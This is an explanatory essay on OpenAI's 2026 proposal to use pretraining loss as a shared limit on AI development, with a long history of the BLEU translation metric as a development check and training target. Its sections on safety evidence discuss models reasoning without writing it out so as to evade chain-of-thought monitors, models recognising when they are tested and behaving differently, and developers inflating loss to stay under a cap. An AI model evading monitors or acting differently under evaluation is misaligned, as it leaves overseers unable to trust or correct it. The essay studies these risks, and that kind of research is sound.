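On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss and suggested using loss to limit development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression is equivalent to prediction because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. He therefore wants perplexity to be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing the measurements shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands,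 but thinks the urgency of shared standards outweighs this.

The chart shows log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, averaged per token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it uses natural logarithms, not base 2. OpenAI measured every model on the same set of held-out code from its own codebase. The loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the most recent models. These values correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.2 equally likely choices per token. These perplexities are far lower than those for speech recognition, partly because code is much more predictable than conversation and partly because a token is often only a piece of a word.

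According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki also links falling loss to advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. He extrapolates that further transformative capabilities will arrive at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. This range includes the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), where a model is on average as uncertain about the next token of code as about a coin toss, but there is no mathematical reason to treat that value as a capability threshold.

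The passage about limits appears in Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers could then go past the limit, and a later limit would have its own condition. He also wants them to agree, before anyone first uses a model in the 0.68–0.7 window, on how to evaluate such models and how to attack one another's arguments that they are safe. OpenAI employees later stressed that the proposal wasn't a specific rule.

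This would give loss its most consequential role so far. It would determine whether a company could proceed with training, even if that company had not chosen the test.

### The acceleration in 2026

The published loss values stayed nearly flat for a long time, then fell steeply. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The main exception to the plateau was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

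METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the change two days after OpenAI's post. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the values for OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out the newest internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and under eight months at the later one.

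Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in computation doesn't make the loss suddenly fall faster. If computation multiplies by the same factor every year, a power law shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor by the same proportion each year, so the absolute improvements get smaller. A sharp acceleration means that computation grew much faster than before, the methods improved, or the measurement changed.

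In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues, as a starting hypothesis, that mostly public facts explain the bend, and faults METR for leaving this explanation out. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI solved its problems and applied its accumulated ideas in a few successive training runs, the curve would drop steeply while the company caught up. The fall would then be partly a one-off, so it would be a mistake to project 0.156 a year into the future.

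The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of held-out data. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, may also distort the curve. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which tends to make tokens longer and harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would understate the progress between those two models. A tokeniser change could explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

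METR's two lines are also based on few models, and release dates lag behind training by different amounts, so neither the slopes nor the date of the bend can be precise. Measures of what finished models can do show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR gave in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why loss departs from its trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, do not. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas the tasks behind such indices often let a model work at length before answering. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less than its usual reports.

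### Comparing one developer with another

A common limit requires a given value to mean the same thing at every company, but log-perplexity per token depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,260. If the first model's tokeniser splits the text into 1,400 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.90. If the second model's tokeniser splits it into 1,800, the average is 0.70, and the second model appears to have reached the window in which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

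Davidmanheim objected that this problem would affect the two leading companies. Anthropic's tokenisers produce many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so its models would look much closer to any limit if loss were compared per token. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and they are right about the arithmetic. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem, which is why the IBM researchers of 1992 reported bits per character. Part of Manheim's complaint, though, is that other people shouldn't have to explain why a proposed rule needs correcting before it treats them fairly.

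The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI's test set is useful because nobody outside the company has seen it, but for the same reason other developers can't check the results or run the test on their own models. If OpenAI shared it, the text could end up in training data, and rivals could fairly object that OpenAI's models have an advantage on OpenAI's style of code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public response was to publish its own curve on 4 December. Anthropic used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, considers this an acceptable start because at first he mainly wants to see how loss changes within each family of models. That would be enough to track progress, but a shared limit requires heights that can be compared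 across developers.

A common limit also reverses the incentive that made perplexity hard to game. Researchers who want a low perplexity have to predict the text better, but a developer under the limit would want a capable model with a high loss, which is much easier to produce. Suppose a model assigned a tenth of its probability at every position to tokens that never occur. Its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, enough to move it from 0.69 to almost 0.80. The relative odds of the real candidates would be unchanged, and the developer could discard those extra tokens when using the model. Similarly, the temperature experiment in speech recognition varied perplexity fourfold with almost no change in errors.

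Zach Stein-Perlman raised this problem in a comment on Manheim's post. Manheim replied that loss after pretraining is still harder to manipulate than most plausible metrics, though he agreed that a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular dataset. An inspector could catch crude tricks by recalibrating the model's probabilities or testing it on a text chosen without notice, but would need access to the model, not just a published loss figure.

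### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything developers do to a model after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason through hard problems. Jared Kaplan made this a central part of Anthropic's reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

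He uses OpenAI's own losses as evidence. Faisal gives the figures alongside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | ECI, Anthropic's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

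GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by no more than 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table and scored below both o1 and o3. With a limit of 0.89, developers could have built o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. A model with a very low loss will be capable, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable and would still be allowed under the limit.

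In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap would not prevent. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. He measured the loss of their base models on text written after all of them had finished training, and corrected for differences between tokenisers. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

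The coefficient on release date measures how much models improved each year at the same loss, which is what Ivanov wanted to know. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% of the overall rate (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't think this refutes the proposal, because progress would still be slower, and he thinks half speed might even be the right amount of slowing.

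Ivanov also tested Ord's second criticism of OpenAI's chart, that newer models train on more code and so have an advantage on a test made of code. He compared models' losses on three mixtures of code, web text and miscellaneous data. The losses correlated strongly across mixtures, and the choice of mixture hardly changed his estimate. This makes it less likely that testing on code badly distorts OpenAI's curve, though the result may not hold for models he couldn't test.

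The 52% comes from a period when developers could also improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would presumably move staff and computation to whatever methods it still allowed, and the rate could rise. OpenAI's models have already improved faster than that. Between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, they gained 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index with almost no change in loss. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new then, so the gains may have been unusually easy, but a cap would give every company a strong reason to look for the next such method.

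The limit's side effects could matter more than how fast progress continues under it. According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to pretrain smaller models and then optimise them more heavily and possibly less safely. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could use the pause to find better ways of training. Stein-Perlman argues that if companies keep discovering better algorithms during the pause, the knowledge accumulates, and whoever first ignores the limit could advance very quickly.

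### Loss compared with computation

Governments have so far mostly used the amount of training computation to decide which models need attention. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computation is easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount, so models below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

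The main argument for limiting loss rather than computation is that a loss limit would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms, since these lower the loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing, but thought it much better than computation alone because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

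Faisal reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, revealed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had assumed the models used far more. A threshold at that level would therefore have missed several of the world's most capable models.

Unlike a limit on loss, a limit on computation can cover reinforcement learning and experiments as well as pretraining. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computation for this reason, with compulsory delays before deployment as his second choice. He argues that a safety regime should slow AI research as a whole, whereas a limit on loss restricts only the models that research produces. A rule could use both limits. The limit on loss would still apply if pretraining became more efficient, and the limit on computation would restrict very large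 amounts of reinforcement learning. Neither would restrict a new post-training method that needed little computation.

### Evidence for a safety limit

Loss has good support as a measure of progress in pretraining. A safety limit also requires evidence that risk rises as loss falls, and that it rises enough near a particular value to justify stopping there. Nobody has shown this for 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki chose the window by extending a trend and acknowledges that he can't name the capabilities that will appear there. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If the earlier levels meant something only in hindsight, there is little reason to expect a company to set the next one correctly in advance.

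Andrew O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that compression of a test text does not "correlate cleanly" with real-world risk. He writes that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with an API key, a credential that gives a program access to other services. He would test finished systems in isolated environments to see which tasks they complete and whether they stay within their permissions. This would measure the relevant behaviour more directly. But Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. This problem affects loss on held-out text much less.

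The best evidence linking loss to safety is about one specific hazard, reasoning that a model does not write out. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that base models with lower perplexity reliably become finished models that can do more work without writing out their reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor can read only what a model writes, so a model that can solve a problem silently can evade the monitor more easily. OpenAI has published data on this relationship for its own models, and the post calls on every leading company to do the same, measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete without visible reasoning.

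This fits Pachocki's proposal better than a general link between loss and danger would, because the milestone he suggests is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, and loss seems to track how soon developers will need one. The hazard also comes from pretraining itself, so the objection about later gains is weaker here. But the relationship may not be stable. The same post cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. It argues that such designs can increase silent reasoning further. If so, a limit calibrated on earlier designs would be too lenient for the new one.

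This evidence resembles the weaker kind of evidence for a medical surrogate, in which patients with a better marker have better outcomes. It comes from models whose developers were trying to lower the loss. The equivalent of a drug trial would impose a limit on loss and measure whether the models built under it were less capable, or easier to monitor, than they would have been without it. Ivanov's regression is the closest available substitute, but he warns that it may not hold once a limit makes later training the only way to improve models.

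The condition for lifting a limit also needs validation. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, a limit on loss would either become a permanent ban or be dropped under commercial pressure, however well developers had measured the loss.

Kaplan wants to share data on loss but would not base a limit on it alone. According to Faisal, he proposes a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI. He would add tests that check directly if a model can get past safety monitors, and an estimate of how far AI has accelerated AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results, since outsiders have no access to unreleased models. The evasion tests and the measure of research speedup relate more directly to the danger Kaplan says developers must avoid, AI improving itself without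 human oversight, but they are much newer than loss and far harder to standardise.

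## BLEU: from development check to published standard to training target

BLEU was the standard score in machine translation for two decades. Four IBM researchers built it to help developers judge translations, and other people later turned it into a training target. This is the reverse of what happened with perplexity, which developers were already minimising during training when researchers began to use it to score models.

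BLEU is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues offered it as a development check that could stand in for skilled human judges "when there is need for quick or frequent evaluations". Developers changed their systems daily and had to decide which changes to keep, but human ratings took weeks or months to collect and couldn't be reused for the next version of a system.

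### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU compares a machine's output with one or more reference translations by professional translators. It starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams (sequences of n words) that also occur in a reference. Repeating a common word can inflate plain precision. If a system outputs "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", every word of the output occurs in the reference, so the single-word precision is 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the count, so that a word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7. The precision for word pairs is zero, because "the the" never occurs in the reference.

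BLEU combines four clipped precisions, p₁ to p₄, for sequences of one to four words. Matches on single words mostly show that a translation has the right content, while longer matches show that it reads fluently.

Precision also rewards a system for leaving words out. The two-word output "of the" has perfect precision for single words and for pairs if the reference happens to contain that phrase. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, which is the share of the reference's words that the output contains. This works badly with several references. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the best recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". Papineni and colleagues instead used a brevity penalty (BP), which lowers the score if the whole output, with c words, is shorter than the references, with r words:

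BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

When there are several references, r uses the one closest in length to each output sentence.

Suppose the four precisions are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the output has 18 words for every 20 in the reference. The product of the precisions is 0.0384, and its fourth root (the geometric mean) is 0.443. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 20/18), or 0.895. BLEU is 0.443 × 0.895, or about 0.40, which researchers usually write as 40. If the output were only "of the" and the reference had 16 words, the penalty alone would limit the score to 0.0009.

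A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a good translation of a single sentence may score zero because it matches no four-word sequences. Over a test set of hundreds of sentences, a system almost always matches a few. The program therefore adds up the counts over the whole test set before it calculates the precisions.

A human translator in the IBM study had a BLEU score of only 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four, since extra references give a translation more chances to match. A score of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the translation is right, and scores are comparable only on the same text with the same references.

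### The 2002 validation

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five English translations of 500 Chinese sentences from about 40 news stories. Three translations came from commercial translation programs, one from a native English speaker, and one from someone who was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English.

Twenty people then rated all five versions of 50 of the sentences, 250 translations in total, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency. The other ten were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years. None was a professional translator. BLEU scores correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and at 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

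These correlations are based on only five data points, from three programs and two human translators. The programs had BLEU scores of 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093, and the humans had 0.193 and 0.257. Almost any metric that could distinguish human translations from machine translations of that time would have produced a high correlation. If the judges' scores had matched BLEU exactly, except with the best and worst programs swapped, the correlation would still have been 0.95.

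BLEU ranked the three programs in the same order as the English speakers did, including two whose average ratings differed by only 0.114. This is better evidence that BLEU is useful to developers than the 0.99 correlation, but it comes from only three programs.

The 0.99 correlation also reflects fluency more than accuracy, because the English speakers couldn't check the translations against the Chinese. The rating scale favored fluency too. According to *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2001), the IBM report that preceded the conference paper, the scale came from the US government's descriptions of writing skill, and a 5 meant writing as well as an educated native speaker.

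The 2001 report calls the result "an encouraging initial study" and anticipates a larger study and work on other languages. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, soon reported correlations of 0.98 for translation from Arabic and between 0.94 and 0.99 for French and Spanish. He had again mixed human and machine translations to check that BLEU worked across a wide range of quality. This was reasonable to check, but a wide range also makes a high correlation easier to get.

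Papineni and colleagues said explicitly that BLEU needed to match human judgement only on average over a test set. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such unfairness to cancel out when developers compared systems, because the developers would score every system against the same references, which came from several translators with different styles. Later researchers mostly used a single reference, and they compared systems whose wording differed systematically.

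### Adoption through government evaluations

DARPA, which had paid for part of IBM's work on BLEU, also funded TIDES, a programme under which NIST ran an annual evaluation of translation from Chinese and Arabic into English. NIST scored the systems with BLEU, which gave the metric official standing, and also had people rate them, which provided a yearly check on BLEU's rankings. In 2002, George Doddington of NIST proposed a variant that gives more credit for matching informative word sequences.

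Other researchers took up the score without the yearly check. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn reported in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any example translations. Workshops commonly ranked systems by BLEU, often without anyone confirming the ranking by hand. The development check had become a published standard within about four years.

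### Tuning systems on BLEU

BLEU became a training target almost as quickly. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced what became the standard method of fitting a translation system to a metric. Statistical systems of the time scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, such as how likely its phrases were as translations and how probable the result was as English. These systems had few weights to set; two that Stanford researchers built in 2010 had 14 and 16.

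Developers couldn't set these weights by the usual small adjustments, because BLEU depends only on the candidate that comes top for each sentence. A very small change in a weight usually leaves every top candidate in place, so BLEU doesn't move at all, and then it jumps when one candidate overtakes another. Och's method makes use of these jumps:

1. The system translates a set of sentences with known reference translations, using its current weights, and keeps a list of the best candidates for each sentence.
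2. The program varies the weights along one line, for example by changing a single weight. Each candidate's total then changes linearly, so the program can calculate exactly where one candidate overtakes another.
3. BLEU is constant between those points. The program computes it once for each interval and moves the weights to the best one.
4. It repeats this along other lines, translates the sentences again with the new weights, adds the new candidates to the lists, and continues until BLEU stops rising.

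For example, if candidate A's total is 5 + w and candidate B's is 3 + 2w, A scores higher when the weight w is below 2, and B scores higher when it is above 2. If the highest-scoring candidate for a second sentence changes at w = 3, the program has to check only three intervals, although w could take any value. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes this as finding the exact "error surface" for each feature and combining the surfaces over all sentences.

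The early correlations between BLEU and human ratings all came from systems not tuned on BLEU. By NIST's 2005 evaluation, most of the automatic Arabic–English systems had been tuned on BLEU before NIST scored them with it.

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, ran a test similar to the drug trial needed to validate a surrogate endpoint. They tuned one system separately on many metrics and had people judge selected results. The metrics included BLEU, TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into a reference translation, and METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and word stems. The table shows how three of the tuned Chinese–English systems scored.

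| Tuned on | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |

Each of the three systems did best on the metric used to tune it, so evaluating by any one metric would have favoured the system tuned on it. The BLEU-tuned system was the least extreme, coming second on both of the other metrics.

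A metric's correlation with human ratings of existing systems turned out to be a poor guide to its value as a training target. TER and METEOR tended to agree with human ratings better than BLEU did, but people tended to prefer systems tuned on BLEU, or on Doddington's variant of it, to those tuned on TER. Whether they preferred them to systems tuned on METEOR depended on the source language. Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and its variant were still the best choice for training.

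They list several reasons why a metric that works well for evaluation may work poorly for training. A training algorithm may exploit a flaw that ordinary systems never trigger. For instance, tuning on BLEU without its brevity penalty would probably produce absurdly short translations. Some metrics are harder to optimise, encourage overfitting or are too slow. Tuning on one version of TER took 393 hours, compared with 24 for BLEU.

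### Reinforcement learning on BLEU

Neural translation systems have millions of weights, too many for Och's method. Developers instead trained them to give the reference translation a high probability, the same kind of objective as pretraining loss. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) points out that this objective doesn't reflect BLEU, and that a system shown only correct translations in training doesn't learn which of two wrong outputs is better.

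Google's engineers therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning after ordinary training. The system produced 15 sample translations of a source sentence, and only those with above-average rewards became more likely. The engineers also kept a small amount of the original objective to stabilise training.

BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used GLEU as the reward instead. GLEU is the lower of precision and recall over sequences of one to four tokens. In their experiments, it correlated well with BLEU over a whole test set. They kept refining the model until BLEU on a development set stopped improving, which took about three days for English–French.

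On the English–French test set, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for single models. On English–German, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development set. The engineers then combined eight English–French models into one system and asked people to rate 500 of its translations on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English–French translations | BLEU | Average human rating |
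| --- | --- | --- |
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points, but the human rating fell by 0.02. The engineers suggest that the 500 rated sentences may be too few, that the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match the quality people perceive.

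A rough calculation favours the last explanation. The neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based one and was rated 0.59 points higher, a gain of about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have raised ratings by about 0.14. If the difference between two systems' ratings varies by about one point from sentence to sentence, the standard error over 500 sentences is 0.045, so a gain of 0.14 would probably have been visible. But the rate comes from comparing two very different kinds of system, so it may not hold for changes to a single one.

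Some of the BLEU gain came from getting the length right. Before reinforcement learning, adjusting two settings that discourage short or incomplete translations raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on the development set. After reinforcement learning, the same adjustments added only 0.2 points, because the system had already learned to cover the whole source sentence.

Because of the human ratings, Google's engineers doubted that reinforcement learning improved anything except BLEU, so they left it out of their experiments on the company's much larger production data. The fall of 0.02 in the ratings is well within chance, so the optimisation had done no clear harm, but it no longer improved quality in a way that people could see.

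Other researchers continued to train systems this way. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) wanted systems to learn from the quick, rough ratings users might give. They simulated these ratings and describe their algorithm as effective at optimising traditional corpus-level metrics.

### Disagreements between BLEU and human judges

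Callison-Burch and colleagues made the first major case against BLEU in 2006, with a theoretical argument and two counterexamples. The argument is based on how BLEU treats word order, which affects the score only because a scrambled sentence matches fewer long word sequences in the references. If two neighbouring words in the output don't match any pair in the references, the sentence can be cut between them and the pieces rearranged without lowering the score.

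One output from NIST's 2005 evaluation begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 tokens, counting punctuation, and 10 of its pairs of adjacent words match a reference. Keeping those pairs intact leaves 18 − 10 = 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. One of these begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm", and it gets the same BLEU score as the original. For some outputs of the system that BLEU ranked second in the same evaluation, the number of orders exceeds 10^73. Words that match no reference can also be replaced without changing the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" would score as well in the first output as "when" and "taken".

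This proves that equal BLEU scores can't guarantee equal quality, but BLEU could still rank real systems correctly. Real systems don't shuffle their phrases at random, and as the output gets closer to a reference, there are fewer ways to rearrange it without lowering the score. The counterexamples were meant to show that the problem occurs in practice.

In the 2005 Arabic–English evaluation, human judges ranked one entry first, but its BLEU score ranked sixth. Across the seven entries, BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in ratings of adequacy, or how much of the original meaning a translation keeps. Without that entry, it explained 87%. For fluency, the figures were 0.2% and 74%. The entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. Judges gave 4s and 5s to their sentence saying that an Iranian minister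 "will not attend" a conference, where the reference had "would boycott". A rival system's garbled version got 2s and 3s, though it shared about as many word sequences with the reference.

In the second counterexample, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a program based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems for French–English translation. They trained one of the statistical systems on just 1/64 of the available data so that its BLEU score would be slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated the quality of Systran's translations.

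In both cases BLEU underrated a system that worked differently from the rest. The six fully automatic entries in the 2005 evaluation were all phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel texts, and BLEU worked well for comparing them. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore accepted it for tracking changes to one system, for comparing similar systems, and even, until someone found a better metric, for tuning weights, but they objected to using it to compare systems built with different methods. They also suggested that researchers revisit ideas they had dropped for failing to raise BLEU, such as using grammar or programs that work out which sense of a word is meant.

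In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) used the methods of medical reviews to collect 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He classified them with a German health institute's thresholds for surrogate endpoints, under which a correlation of 0.85 or more is high and one below 0.70 is low. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high, but correlations were poor for single texts and for programs that generate text from data.

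The correlations also varied widely on what should have been the same task. At the WMT conferences from 2007 to 2016, the correlation for German–English news ranged from 0.12 to 0.90, and for English–German from −0.43 to 0.83. Mathur and colleagues think rule-based systems may explain the low values up to 2012, because several of these systems were strong but got low BLEU scores, as Systran had. If they are right, BLEU's record improved because few teams were still entering such systems by 2016.

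Reiter also criticizes the human evaluations. Only one of the 34 papers compared whole systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all its correlations were low or negative. No paper measured the effect on real users. He suspects that online translation companies have run many such tests, and he would like them to publish how the results correlate with BLEU. He concludes that the evidence supports using BLEU for its original purpose, sorting good ideas from bad during development, but not as the main evidence in a scientific paper.

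Mathur and colleagues (2020) showed that outlying systems can make BLEU's correlation with human ratings look stronger than it is. For English–Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. Outliers can also have the opposite effect. For Gujarati–English, removing one raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Because authors and reviewers use BLEU to decide whether one system is better than another, the researchers then compared it with human ratings on 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 WMT contest.

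People judged one system better than the other in half the cases where BLEU showed no statistically significant difference. They found no significant difference between more than half of the pairs that BLEU separated by a significant margin of up to 3 points, and judged about a quarter of the pairs 3 to 5 points apart to be of similar quality. Most published papers reported gains of 1 to 2 points, which corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time, and almost none reported a gain large enough to be trustworthy.

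These error rates depend on the human ratings being right. For the 2019 ratings, annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100, a method that later research found unreliable for high-quality translations. Some of BLEU's apparent errors could therefore have been the annotators' errors. But the other metrics were compared with the same ratings, and three of them made fewer errors than BLEU.

### What researchers reported

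None of this had much effect on what researchers published. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers that compared translation systems, published at the main conferences from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, it appeared with no other metric and no human evaluation, and this share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade, but 89% of these never appeared in a conference paper on translation other than the one that proposed them.

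Significance testing became less common over the same period. In 2011, 65% of the papers tested whether a difference between scores could be due to chance. No later year matched that, and the share fell sharply after 2016. To show that a large difference in scores does not remove the need for a test, Marie and colleagues took the output of a strong Japanese–English system and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not statistically significant because the whole drop came from one sentence.

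By 2019–2020, nearly 40% of papers also compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier papers. Copying scores saves researchers from rebuilding the earlier systems, but BLEU depends on how the scoring program splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Changing these settings raised the score of the same Japanese–English translations from 25.5 to as much as 27.8, a bigger gain than most papers claimed for a new method.

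Marie and colleagues think that researchers stayed with BLEU partly to compare their results with earlier work, and partly because they felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Some also faced pressure from reviewers. One reviewer for a 2017 conference wrote that they were "rather suspicious" of authors who had reported METEOR but not BLEU.

### The call to stop, and the case for keeping BLEU

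The organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics contest, Freitag, Rei and colleagues, subtitled their report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (2022), "Stop Using BLEU". Instead of collecting the usual ratings, they had professional translators and other trained raters mark each error in a translation and its severity. They used these judgments to rank 20 metrics over 201 combinations of language pair, type of text and method of comparison. BLEU came 19th, and last among the 13 metrics that use a reference translation. Neural networks trained on human ratings, such as MetricX and COMET, ranked highest and did better than BLEU on all four types of text.

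Several of the organisers worked at Google and Unbabel, which develop some of the winning metrics, so they had an interest in the result. But the result agrees with earlier findings by people without that interest, and BLEU had lost to other metrics in every earlier round of the contest.

In the same report, translations chosen with BLEU had fewer errors than those chosen with COMET for two of three language pairs. The organisers had one system produce 256 candidates for each sentence, then used each metric to choose the candidate most similar to the others. For English–German, the average error score was 0.96 with BLEU and 1.08 with COMET (lower is better). For English–Russian, the scores were 1.85 and 2.10. COMET did better on Chinese–English, with 2.87 against 3.00. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they are consistent with the Stanford experiment, in which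 the metrics that agreed best with human judges didn't produce the best translations.

This may be because BLEU's crudeness is hard to exploit. A system can raise its score only by producing more of the words and word sequences that a human translator used, and it has no access to the human translation when it translates a new text. That limits how far BLEU can rise without any improvement in the translation. It would also explain why Google's reinforcement learning was wasted effort but didn't make the translations visibly worse.

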